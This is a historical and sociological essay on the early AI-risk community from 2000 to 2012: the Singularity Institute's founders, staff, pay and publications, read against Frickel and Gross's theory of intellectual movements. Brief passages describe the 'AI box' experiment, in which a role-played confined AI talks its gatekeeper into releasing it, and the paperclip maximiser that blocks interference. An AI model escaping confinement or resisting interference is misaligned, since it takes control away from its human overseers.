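# Who worried about AI risk before machine learning did: the academic and professional standing of the early community, 2000–2012

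## The people and places that kept AI risk in discussion, 2000–2012

Between 2000 and 2012, a few people worried about AI risk, the possibility that a machine more capable than humans might pursue goals harmful to them. The Singularity Institute, a small American charity, did much to keep the idea under discussion, as did a handful of online forums and some philosophers at Oxford. A few AI researchers and donors helped.

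The argument was older than any of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *Reducing long-term catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence*, traced it to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would soon far surpass human intelligence, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) quote this condition in full in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

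The people in this history worried about harm that an AI could cause without malice. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described an AI that could build its own robots at some point in the next hundred years and displace human civilisation as a side effect, by using up the carbon, oxygen or physical space that people need to live. In a well-known illustration by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, a superintelligent system with the trivial goal of making as many paperclips as possible has reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to block anyone who tries to interfere. Bostrom used the term "existential risk" for dangers that threaten the survival of the species.

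The institute called the alternative Friendly AI, meaning a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humans. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated it as a design problem. He asked what cognitive architecture would produce a benevolent machine, how an AI's psychology would differ from a human's, and how far the designers could choose those differences.

### The settings, in order

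The SL4 mailing list came first, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000. Subscribers discussed superintelligent AI, existential risks and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's half-joking scale of how alarming listeners find ideas about the future.

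Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins), both internet entrepreneurs. They used "Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The institute had tax-exempt status by April 2001 and moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005.

Also in 2005, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Its researchers studied existential threats from advanced AI along with other large questions about humanity's prospects.

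The institute, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summits, public conferences on emerging technology in general. The first was held at Stanford on 13 May 2006, and they ran every year until 2012. In *The Singularity Wars*, a supporter's guide to these confusingly named bodies, Joshua Fox (2013) called the summits "always off-topic" for the institute because speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them.

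In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about why people reason badly and how they might do better. Yudkowsky wrote there at great length on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. In February 2009 he used those posts to seed his own community site, LessWrong.

Two of the six settings were about rationality rather than machines, partly for recruitment. The institute was short of people who could think sensibly about a strange subject, and in its 2009 review, which Timelines quotes, it described LessWrong as a key place to find them. Fox thought the tactic had worked very well for bringing in researchers and organisers but had been a distraction as a strategy for dealing with AI.

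### The institute's change of aim

Yudkowsky (2000) proposed the institute in *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000, seven months before it existed, as a way to get superhuman AI built rather than to address its risks. He planned to start with a "seed AI", a program that would be less intelligent than a human at first but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. The target date was 2010, preferably 2005. He was in a hurry because he then thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he saw AI as the way to get past that danger in time. He wanted supporters ready to fight or evade regulation of AI development, and mentioned Australia and China as places where the programming could go if American law got in the way.

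In January 2024, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the institute has been called since 2013, wrote that its founders had assumed greater-than-human intelligence entailed greater-than-human morality. If that were true, there would be little to fear from a machine more intelligent than its makers.

The Singularity Institute's 2012 newsletter oversimplified its history by claiming that it had argued since its founding that self-improving AI was an existential risk. The institute did discuss safety early, but as a property of the machine it meant to build. In the notice of its tax-exempt status, carried on the website of the Foresight Institute (2001), a nanotechnology organisation, the Singularity Institute listed Friendly AI among its subjects and said it was starting to press the idea on other AI projects. It gave its long-term purpose as designing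 and teaching the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI. *Creating Friendly AI* followed in June 2001. In July the institute launched Flare, a programming language meant to help with the building.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in 2001 he had regarded Friendly AI as just a precaution. He changed his mind because of the idea of an optimisation process, a physical system that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes, and could steer towards any outcome depending on the goal someone gives it. On this view, greater intelligence doesn't bring any particular morality with it. But he admitted that he wasn't sure what order these events came in, let alone which year, and a reader who remembered the period replied that most of it had happened about a year earlier.

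Yudkowsky (2008) was more definite a few days later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that in "late 2002" he looked back at his designs from 1997 and concluded that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been lethal. He decided that he had to stop and say he wasn't ready to write code. He added that this was embarrassing to say among people who gave credit for having a project with programmers on it.

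Other accounts vary around that date. MIRI's chief executive put the organisation's shift at "around 2003", the history on MIRI's website spreads it over 2000 to 2003, and Burden and colleagues consider the date unclear. I suspect searching for a single day won't give a much better answer, because the man and the organisation were changing at different speeds.

The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, which is consistent with a halt in development. But in April of that year Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers". From 2007 its tax filings listed its first purpose as developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. In 2008 it gave a grant to help found OpenCog, a project to build such a system, led by its own director of research, Ben Goertzel. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, and that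 year the institute changed its stated purpose to developing the theory of safe self-improving AI. Yudkowsky's thinking therefore changed around late 2002, but the institute stayed partly involved in building AI until about 2010. The timing matters when counting the people who worried about AI risk, because someone who joined SL4 in 2000 hoping for a Singularity by 2005 was not yet worried about AI, whatever they came to believe later.

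### A small scene with shared members

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) described it as the only organisation dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. This was roughly right, since the Oxford institute also studied many other subjects. If annual fundraising grew by $500,000, the Singularity Institute hoped to hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer programme and offer some prizes. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's reading of the tax filings, found that the institute's assets would not cover a year's spending.

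The audience for AI risk was much larger than the number of people working on it. By 2011 the Summit drew about 1,000 people and LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month, but most of those visitors came to read about reasoning, and many Summit speakers had no stake in AI risk. Only four people took part in the institute's week-long workshop on the mathematics of Friendly AI in November 2012, and the institute estimated in its newsletter that "hundreds of people" worldwide were involved in understanding and reducing AI risk. This report therefore counts as core contributors only people who gave sustained work or writing to AI risk in these years. Including readers, donors and occasional sympathisers would make the community look larger and more distinguished than it was.

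The core contributors were involved in each other's institutions, so adding up the membership of the six settings would count some of them three or four times. Hanson, who ran Overcoming Bias, taught economics at George Mason University and was a research associate of Bostrom's institute. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog whether a single AI could suddenly outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom co-edited. Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute co-wrote a paper on how badly people predict AI. Goertzel was on SL4 years before he had a post at the Singularity Institute. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued with him on SL4 about whether Kurzweil wanted to influence the future or only to predict it.

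### Outsiders, supposedly

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross have argued that a new intellectual movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people have complaints against the central ideas of their day. The early AI risk community, as usually described, seems to fit this pattern poorly. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* noted that Yudkowsky never attended college and heard "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his prose. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of the Singularity, at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it.

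The same small community also included an Oxford philosopher who ran an institute and an economics professor who ran a blog. Whether its members were "outsiders" depends on whom one counts and which field's standards one applies. An Oxford post in philosophy might carry little weight with people who build AI systems. The question is what degrees, posts, reputations and resources these people had, and whether that is the standing Frickel and Gross would lead one to expect.

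### Why stop at 2012

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute told supporters that it had spent 12 years largely on "movement-building" and would now put much more of its money into research. It had just sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate venture that taught next-generation technology, and the new Center for Applied Rationality had taken over its work on reasoning. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013, though Burden and colleagues date the change to 2012. The main reason was to avoid confusion with Singularity University, but MIRI (2013) also cited researchers who had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".

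A bigger change came from outside this community in 2012, when better hardware let researchers scale up neural networks, an idea decades old. The results in image recognition, and later in Atari games and Go, changed what people thought machines could do. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and was praised by Bill Gates and Elon Musk. People who took up the worry after that could point to working systems and famous supporters, while those who raised it before 2012 had little more than the argument itself.

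## What Frickel and Gross mean by high-status complainants

Frickel and Gross think a good argument rarely starts an intellectual movement by itself. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), an interview for MIRI's website, Frickel told Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, that it is largely a mistake to believe the best new ideas drive science, though scientists may find the belief comforting. He said new ideas are necessary, but they succeed when their champions build networks and alliances strong enough to overturn an orthodoxy or defeat a rival.

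The theory behind this remark had appeared nine years earlier in Frickel and Gross's *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005). They asked under what social conditions an intellectual movement is most likely to emerge, win followers and prestige, and gain some institutional stability. They drew much of their answer from research on social movements, and they looked at intellectual movements that had failed as well as ones that had succeeded. Sociologists still teach the article, which appears alongside Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* on the University of Arizona's *Science Knowledge Innovation Reading List 2026* (2026).

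### Six features and four propositions

A scientific/intellectual movement, or SIM, is a collective effort to pursue a research programme or "project for thought" against resistance from other scientists or intellectuals. Frickel and Gross give SIMs six features. The people at the core share a fairly coherent programme for changing what others think or study, and they pursue it consciously. Their practices break with what colleagues expect; if nobody objects, they are doing ordinary research. This makes a SIM political, in that its members want to change who gets power, attention and other scarce resources. Its members act together in an organised way. A SIM lasts for a limited time. SIMs also differ in their aims. Some raise neglected topics, while others bring a new theory to an old topic, promote a new method or try to redraw the boundaries between fields.

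Under Frickel and Gross's definition, a hundred people who privately hold the same unpopular opinion are not a scientific/intellectual movement (SIM), so counting the people who worried about AI risk would not by itself show that a SIM existed.

Frickel and Gross then offer four propositions:

1. A SIM is more likely to emerge when "high-status intellectual actors" have complaints against what they take to be the central ideas of the day.
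2. A SIM is more likely to succeed when its members can get key resources, such as jobs, research money, prestige, and rare equipment or data.
3. A SIM is more likely to succeed when its members have places, such as laboratories, conferences and academic departments, where they can spend time with potential recruits.
4. The success of a SIM depends on how well its members present their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the field.

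The high-status proposition, the first on the list, is about how movements begin, while the rest are about which movements succeed. If eminent people start a movement and it collapses five years later for lack of money, that isn't evidence against the high-status proposition.

All four propositions assume that other things are equal, according to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article. Muehlhauser described them as a starting point that looked promising given existing case studies, and Frickel didn't object. The philosopher Daniel Little, in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), thought the phrase "general theory" overstated what Frickel and Gross were attempting. He preferred to call it a set of generalisations about what helps or hinders intellectual movements, and wanted more detail on how particular institutions and networks had produced particular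 changes.

### Why status should matter

Frickel and Gross argue that a movement is more likely to begin when high-status people have a real grievance against prevailing ideas. A movement needs people with such a grievance, but acting on it puts their careers at risk. High-status people are established enough to bear that risk, and they command resources that a movement needs.

The strictest part of Frickel and Gross's theory is the claim about grievance. Little reads it as a necessary condition, because people without a grievance are not psychologically ready to join a movement. On Frickel and Gross's account, the wish for prestige or advantage can't by itself explain why people take that risk.

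A grievance in this sense is more specific than a worry. An astronomer who worries about asteroids has a grievance only if they think their colleagues are wrong about asteroids or wrong to ignore them. Neglect is enough, because Frickel and Gross count movements that raise neglected topics as SIMs. The complainants can also be mistaken about what their colleagues believe, because their grievance is with the field's current central ideas as they understand them.

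Academics who promote an unpopular theory mainly risk their reputations. They depend on other academics for grants, jobs and publication, and can lose all of these if they become known for odd ideas. A lecturer on a three-year contract has more to fear than a professor with a permanent post, who can publish something colleagues dislike and still draw a salary. The professor may also have research money, students in need of a topic and enough influence to organise a conference.

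Koppman and Leahey (2019), in *Who moves to the methodological edge*, applied similar reasoning to a smaller kind of dissent, the use of unconventional research methods. They predicted that scholars at high-status institutions would use such methods more, because status protects people whose work colleagues may undervalue. They predicted the same of men, and set out to test both ideas with publication data and 25 interviews. They also expected people already committed to something like interdisciplinary research to take up unconventional methods, which has little to do with status and suggests that some people may dissent because they already see themselves as dissenters.

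The reasoning about risk is incomplete, however, because someone with no academic career cannot lose one. A self-taught writer is at least as free to attack the experts as a tenured professor is, and both are freer than a lecturer on a short contract. If risk were all that mattered, we would expect movements to come from the top of a field and from outside it, with few from the middle.

The case for expecting high-status founders rests mainly on resources, which self-taught writers usually lack. In *R5*'s summary, Frickel and Gross consider money and opportunities to publish the two fundamental resources. A person who can get both without a university is an exception to the argument, at least while a movement is starting. Universities matter more later, because Frickel and Gross think a movement's members must eventually hold secure academic posts for it to succeed.

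### Garfinkel against Parsons

One of Frickel and Gross's examples is the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who took his doctorate under Talcott Parsons of Harvard, the leading theorist in American sociology after the Second World War. Parsons explained social order largely by the norms and values that people absorb from their society. Garfinkel came to think that this account left out the work people do, moment by moment, to make everyday situations intelligible to each other. The study of that work became known as ethnomethodology.

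In his best-known demonstrations, the "breaching experiments", Garfinkel had students break an unspoken rule, for example by behaving like lodgers in their own family homes, and report how other people tried to make sense of it. Healy (2011) remarked in *Harold Garfinkel* that introductory courses often use these experiments to get laughs, but considered Garfinkel's essays a deep critique of Parsons's approach to human action.

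The grievance and its target, the most prominent theory in the field, are clear enough, but Garfinkel's status is less clear. The sociologist Randall Collins wrote in The Sociological Eye's *Part 1. Downstream from Goffman* that Garfinkel developed his position in the 1950s but remained "a shadowy figure until the mid-1960s". During that time he had a Harvard doctorate, a famous supervisor and a post at the University of California, Los Angeles, but not yet much of a reputation.

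He therefore looks more like a well-connected younger scholar than an eminent one who turned on the orthodoxy. Frickel and Gross think older, high-status intellectuals are best placed to lead a movement because they have freedom and resources. Well-connected younger scholars are nearly as well placed, though they still lack protection from the pressures of the field. Frickel and Gross expect younger thinkers to lead more of the movements that arise within intellectual life, and older ones to lead more of those with ties to outside politics, where the risk to a career is greater.

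This allowance makes the proposition more realistic but harder to test, because most founders of successful movements knew somebody important. If their later fame also counts as status, the proposition can hardly fail, since founding a successful movement often makes people famous. A fair test considers only the status people had when they first made the complaint. By that rule, Garfinkel was well placed in the 1950s because of his training and his job, and his later fame is irrelevant.

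### The case for newcomers and marginal people

The opposite view is that people with high status are the last to attack the ideas that gave it to them. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu supplied much of the theory for this in *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (1991). He described science as a field, a social space in which people compete for a kind of authority that matters only to those taking part. He called that authority "capital" and said scientists get one kind from competitors who recognise their results and another from institutions, above all universities, that give them an official position.

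How much capital people have affects whether they try to preserve the existing order or overturn it, because those who have won a lot have something to protect. A senior professor who built a career on a theory, for example, will probably not be the first to complain about it. Bourdieu also thought that scientific authority tends to turn into social authority over time, which its holders can use to resist a new rival.

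*The genius of the amateur*, a defence of outsiders in science published in Works in Progress, gives some evidence for this. When an eminent scientist dies, their direct collaborators publish less, other scientists publish more, and these newcomers' work becomes more likely to be highly cited. This suggests that powerful people do keep others out, whether or not they mean to. But the newcomers are also scientists, and were outsiders only to one circle of collaborators.

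In an earlier essay, available in Spanish as *El campo científico*, Bourdieu argued that scientists' ambitions rise with the recognition they have. A rare degree is a form of starting capital that gives a young researcher the confidence to aim high and leads others to expect it. These researchers are more likely to choose risky, wide-ranging work that could lead to a grand theory or to nothing, while others stick to a safe specialty. If Bourdieu is right about this and about outsiders, standing makes people more able to attempt something radical but gives them less reason to want to.

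Bourdieu also thought that entering a scientific field was hard, because newcomers have to learn its assumptions and master the techniques for rephrasing everyday questions as scientific ones. A doctoral student who does this and then rebels is a newcomer in his sense, but a self-taught critic who never does it remains outside the field. People inside may not recognise that critic's arguments as a contribution to their subject.

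In *Thinking Outside the Master's House* (2009), Mikaila Arthur challenged Frickel and Gross more directly, arguing that many new disciplines come from collective action by political and intellectual outsiders rather than elites. Her cases were the beginnings of women's studies and Asian American studies in the United States. In the 2014 interview, Frickel listed her work among the studies that had added to the theory without challenging its basic argument. That reading is generous, since her paper presents its model "in contrast" to his.

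Frickel and Gross never claimed that only elites start movements, which would be hard to reconcile with Arthur's cases. Little notes that they also describe movements arising when people previously absent from a field enter it in large numbers. Their example is the women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the accepted wisdom did not match their experience. *Scientific/Intellectual Movements Remedying Epistemic Injustice* (2022) similarly treats indigenous studies as a SIM that can correct unfairness in whose knowledge researchers take seriously.

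In the American cases, the newcomers could also draw on social movements outside the university. Frickel described Arthur's contribution as a better account of how such movements cause change within it. Outsiders with a large political movement behind them can put pressure on a university even if no professor supports them. A few dozen people with an unusual theory and no such movement are in a much weaker position, so the case of women's studies doesn't show that low status is generally no obstacle.

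The sociologist Neil McLaughlin looked for a middle ground between these views in the career of Erich Fromm, a German psychoanalyst who revised Freud's theory. Fromm was "close to the center but on the relative margins" of psychoanalysis, a position McLaughlin called "optimal marginality". Someone in that position is far enough from the centre to doubt the orthodoxy but close enough to have allies, training and an audience. McLaughlin argued that this was why Fromm had more influence than other, less well-placed revisers of Freud.

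This seems plausible, and it would describe Garfinkel well too. However, "close to the centre but on the margins" is a loose description. Almost anyone who changed a field must have had some connection to it and some distance from its leaders, so a historian who looks for optimal marginality in a successful innovator's life will usually find it. The idea is useful only if the historian decides beforehand what counts as near or far.

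### Four measures of standing

Deciding beforehand who has high status requires a way to measure it. Status has four main parts. Credentials are degrees and formal training in the subject. Position is a post at an institution respected in the field, along with any authority the post carries over hiring, teaching or publication. Recognition is the judgement of peers, as seen in peer-reviewed publications, citations, prizes and invitations to speak. Resources include money, staff, equipment and access to outlets for one's work.

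The first three correspond fairly closely to Bourdieu's starting capital, institutional authority and peer recognition. Resources are different because they can come from people who know nothing about the field. A rich donor can quickly give an amateur a salary and assistants, but can't make critics respect the amateur's work. The assistants may eventually help earn that respect.

The four are better kept separate than added into a single score. A self-taught person with plenty of money and a professor with a good name but no grant might get the same score, but to start a movement, the self-taught person would need to get people to listen, while the professor would need help.

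Standing also depends on the field, because different people do the judging. Politika's *Field*, an encyclopedia entry on Bourdieu's concept, describes fields as separate social spheres with their own rules and interests. Consider an invented philosophy lecturer who writes about the risks of AI:

| Measure | Standing in philosophy | Standing in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Doctorate from a respected department | No degree in computer science |
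| Position | Permanent lectureship | None |
| Recognition | A dozen articles in good philosophy journals | A few citations from AI researchers |
| Resources | A small grant and two doctoral students | No programmers or computing budget |

Whether this lecturer is a high-status complainant depends on which field the complaint is about. The lecturer is a moderately successful insider when complaining that philosophers have neglected the question of what a very intelligent machine would want, but has almost no standing in AI when complaining that AI researchers are building machines without asking how to control them.

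Frickel and Gross's proposition about high-status complainants refers to "the central intellectual tendencies of the day", which leaves unclear whether a complainant must rank highly among the people whose ideas are under attack. On a narrow reading, only senior AI researchers could be high-status complainants against AI, while a wide reading would include any eminent intellectual. The narrow reading fits the argument about resources better, because a philosopher cannot hire AI researchers, examine their students or edit their journals.

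A critic from a neighbouring field can be as secure as a professor in the field they criticise, but lack that professor's influence over it. AI researchers, for example, have no say over a philosophy lecturer's salary, so the lecturer can annoy them with little risk. The danger comes from fellow philosophers, who may not consider speculation about machines serious philosophy.

Some standing does carry over. Bourdieu observed that a scientist's official position affects how people judge their technical ability, especially in fields that are less independent of the outside world. Journalists, donors and civil servants are even less able than scientists in other fields to judge the technical work, so they may give considerable weight to a university's name. The lecturer's title could therefore help to raise money for work on AI risk.

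### Why one movement settles little

Even with a clear measure of standing, a single movement is weak evidence about the high-status proposition, because the proposition concerns likelihood. Suppose 100 groups with an intellectual complaint have high-status members who share it, and 10 of those groups (10%) become movements. Suppose another 1,000 groups have a complaint but no such members, and 20 of those (2%) become movements. The proposition is true in this example, since a group with high-status complainants is five times as likely to become a movement, but 20 of the 30 movements have no high-status complainants.

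Yet 20 of the 30 movements begin in groups without high-status complainants, because there are so many more of those groups. The proposition is therefore compatible with Arthur's claim that outsiders found many new disciplines. It is also compatible with Bourdieu's suggestion that people at the top have less reason to rebel, which would help to explain why groups with high-status complainants are scarce.

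A person might think it equally likely that these invented rates hold or that status makes no difference, in which case all 1,100 groups have the same chance and 30 of them become movements. If the proposition is true, about 67% of movements lack high-status complainants. If status makes no difference, about 91% do, the same share as among all the groups. The person's confidence in the proposition should therefore fall from 50% to about 42% if a movement picked at random had no high-status complainants, and rise to about 79% if it had them.

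People write histories of the movements that became famous, so the sample isn't random, and fame may itself depend on the founders' status. The absence of groups that never became movements is a bigger problem. The invented example has 1,070 of them, and we couldn't calculate the 10% or the 2% without them. Frickel and Gross tried to avoid studying only successes by including failed movements, but even a failed movement emerged. Testing a claim about emergence requires groups that had a complaint but never became a movement, and such groups leave few records.

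Frickel was aware of at least part of this. He told Muehlhauser that case studies alone do not produce general knowledge, and that he wanted comparisons across disciplines, countries and decades. He had difficulty finding a systematic way to identify SIMs to compare.

A single movement that began without a grievance would refute Frickel and Gross's claim that a grievance is necessary. For the rest of their argument, a single case is more useful for checking the reasoning than for estimating how often its predictions hold. A researcher can find out what a movement's founders were complaining about, what they risked by complaining, and where they found money and an audience. If the founders had no academic careers to lose and found money outside the universities, they could avoid the obstacles that led Frickel and Gross to expect high-status founders, even if few other groups have done the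 same.

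## The founders and staff of the Singularity Institute

None of the three people who founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 had an academic career. Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 and, according to Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, had not attended high school or college. He had been writing about superhuman AI since he was 17, but only on the internet. Timelines dates his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996 and "Coding a Transhuman AI", a design document, to 1998.

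In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute called Brian and Sabine Atkins internet entrepreneurs. That may be right for Brian, though the plan doesn't name his business. But Sabine Atkins (2000), in *Introducing another Atkins*, told a transhumanist mailing list that she was 30, had moved from Germany in July, and was a foreign language correspondent switching to web development and system administration. She had met her husband on the same list. The founders therefore had no obvious standing in AI, but they had an online discussion group in common.

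### The staff after 2000

The institute announced Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004 and Michael Anissimov as advocacy director a month later. Emerson's earlier career is unclear. He stayed for five years, during which Peter Thiel became a donor. Anissimov was about 20 when he was appointed, based on a biography on the website World Transformed that gives his age as 21 in 2005, when he helped come up with the idea for the Summit. Both jobs involved running and publicising the institute, so neither hire added to its standing in research.

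Ben Goertzel, who became director of research in 2007, was unusual among the staff in having a doctorate, which was in mathematics.

Michael Vassar became president in February 2009 and still held the post in early 2011. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, he went to Penn State at 16 to study biochemistry, then worked in several biology laboratories and at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), he also listed an MBA from Drexel University, Peace Corps service in Kazakhstan, a job at the insurance broker Aon, and his most recent job, as founder and chief strategist of an online music licensing firm.

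Before he joined, Vassar had written about the dangers of technology, mostly nanotechnology. He had analysed the risks of molecular manufacturing with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, and had contributed a report, "Corporate Cornucopia", to a task force of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. This work gave him some recognition among people who worried about nanotechnology, but his business experience and ability to raise money were probably more important to the institute. He had played what he called a major role in arranging matching funds for its 2007 fundraising drive.

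Carl Shulman had the most conventionally impressive CV on the staff. According to World Transformed, he had a philosophy degree from Harvard, had attended New York University's law school, and had worked at the law firm Reed Smith and the hedge fund Clarium Capital Management. He had known the institute's ideas since at least 2005, when he took part in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments. Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk Shulman, the human gatekeeper, into letting it out, which Shulman did.

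Anna Salamon was recruiting fellows by the end of 2009 and worked on The Uncertain Future, a website that let visitors build a consistent forecast from their own judgements about technology. Her degrees are unclear. She later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and became its executive director, according to *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016).

Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk did research, and Jasen Murray ran the programme for visiting fellows. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had joined as an intern in September 2009. Two months later she uncovered an embezzlement, and partly for that reason the institute hired her as chief compliance officer in December. The institute reported a loss of $118,803 that year, a large sum for an organisation of its size.

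Luke Muehlhauser rose fastest at the institute. In *My Own Story*, from *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled losing his Christian faith, starting a blog called Common Sense Atheism and interviewing philosophers for a podcast. Around mid-2010 he found LessWrong, where he read I. J. Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion. After a week of looking for counterarguments, he accepted that one was likely to happen. He spent the next month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written, then applied for a fellowship, left his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley.

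The institute hired Muehlhauser in September 2011 and made him executive director in November, less than a year and a half after he first came across the idea. Danaylov (2012) mentioned in *Luke Muehlhauser* that the two of them had discussed criticism of his lack of a university degree. Muehlhauser thought his colleagues had promoted him partly because they could see he was serious about rationality and willing to say "oops" and change his mind. LessWrong prized these virtues, so he had earned high standing in that community when he had little elsewhere.

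The table gives each person's standing when they joined. "Unclear" means that the facts are missing from the accounts used here, not that the person lacked a degree or a good job.

| Person, and year of joining or taking office | Credentials | Position | Recognition | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2000 | No high school or college | None in academia | Known online for self-published essays | Unclear |
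| Brian Atkins, 2000 | Unclear | Internet entrepreneur | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sabine Atkins, 2000 | Unclear | Foreign language correspondent | Mostly a silent reader of a transhumanist list | Unclear |
| Ben Goertzel, 2007 | Doctorate in mathematics | Head of Novamente, an AI company | Co-editor of an academic book on general AI | Novamente's code and designs |
| Michael Vassar, 2009 | Biochemistry degree, MBA | Chief strategist of a music licensing firm | Papers on nanotechnology risk | Contacts who could provide matching funds |
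| Carl Shulman, by 2009 | Harvard philosophy degree, some law school | Earlier jobs at a hedge fund and a law firm | Unclear | Unclear |
| Luke Muehlhauser, 2011 | No degree | None in academia | Popular blog and podcast on atheism | A following of blog readers |
| Emerson, Anissimov, Salamon, de Blanc, Rayhawk, Murray, Willey | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

In November 2011 a member of staff, very probably Shulman, replied to critics in a LessWrong discussion of the institute's rigour and conceded that there were "no PhDs on staff". This partly fills the gap in the last row. Whatever degrees Salamon and the others had, nobody working there at the time had a PhD, the usual qualification for a research career.

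### Pay and budget

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, interviewed Murray and others from the institute and took notes on what everyone earned. The figures are rough estimates from a conversation, though Willey later corrected some of the notes.

| Staff | Pay in early 2011 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | About $80,000 a year |
| Vassar | About $60,000 a year |
| Willey | About $50,000 a year |
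| Salamon | About $36,000 a year |
| De Blanc, Rayhawk and Murray | Room and board, plus $1,500 a month |
| Other fellows | Room and board |

The notes contain no figure for Shulman. They are also inconsistent about who received the stipend. According to one sentence, all the fellows did, but according to the next, only de Blanc, Rayhawk and Murray did. The second version is more specific and fits better with the terms the institute had advertised in 2009, which offered fellows room, board and sometimes airfare but no stipend.

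Total spending was around $500,000 a year, including $226,000 for the four salaries and about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, for the fellows' programme. That left roughly $94,000 for everything else, if the Summit covered its own costs, as the staff told Karnofsky. Income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000.

Yudkowsky earned a third more than the president, so the institute apparently considered him its most valuable member. *SIAI*, written by a prospective donor, reports that the institute paid him through research grants from 2002 to 2005. The institute put its officers on salaries from 2006. The donor thought Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer. One tax filing shows him earning $95,000 in 2009, but he said the payroll company had counted an extra month.

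These were real jobs, but they gave the staff little standing among academics. A university usually makes someone a research fellow after comparing them with other candidates, and people elsewhere treat the title as a sign of quality. At the Singularity Institute, the title meant that the institute had chosen to support that person's work. The institute's fellows also had no permanent posts, and one donor provided more than a third of its funding.

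The arrangement let Yudkowsky spend his whole working week on a subject few university departments would have paid him to study. He did not have to teach or apply for grants, and nobody could fire him for failing to publish in the right journals. The institute's funding was modest but steady, and it came from outside the universities.

When Karnofsky asked in February 2011 whether extra funding would let the institute expand, the staff said they had no immediate plans for it, though Vassar had an idea for a panel of experts on subjects such as nutrition. But after Muehlhauser became director, he told the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, in *High impact interview 1*, that funding was the institute's main limiting factor. He estimated that a small team of elite mathematicians would cost as little as $5 million a year, about ten times the institute's entire budget in Karnofsky's notes.

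### The publication record

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute, which had a small staff, told supporters that it had published more than 30 research papers and dozens of original research articles on LessWrong. It used "published" broadly. Its 2011 plan had named six "foundational publications", but only Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) was in a book from an academic press. The other five, including *Creating Friendly AI* and Yudkowsky's long paper on decision theory, were reports, essays or preprints that no journal or publisher had accepted.

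The institute's list of papers and talks for 2009, reproduced in *SIAI*, gives a better idea of where its staff could present their work. Four of the ten items were talks at its own Singularity Summit. Another four were papers on subjects such as arms control and the ethics of superintelligent machines, written for European and Asia-Pacific conferences on computing and philosophy. Salamon gave an invited talk on forecasting at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. The last item was a mathematical paper by de Blanc on whether an idealised AI's expected-utility calculations would settle on a definite value.

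The people outside the institute's own circle who heard its work were mostly philosophers and others interested in the ethics of computing. De Blanc's paper was the closest thing on the list to technical AI research. Karnofsky, who had other doubts about the institute's credibility, considered publications in philosophy to be of questionable relevance to building safe AI. This seems a little harsh, because deciding what goals a machine should have is partly a philosophical problem. But his point holds for the institute's standing among AI researchers, who wouldn't have given much weight to a paper on consequentialism.

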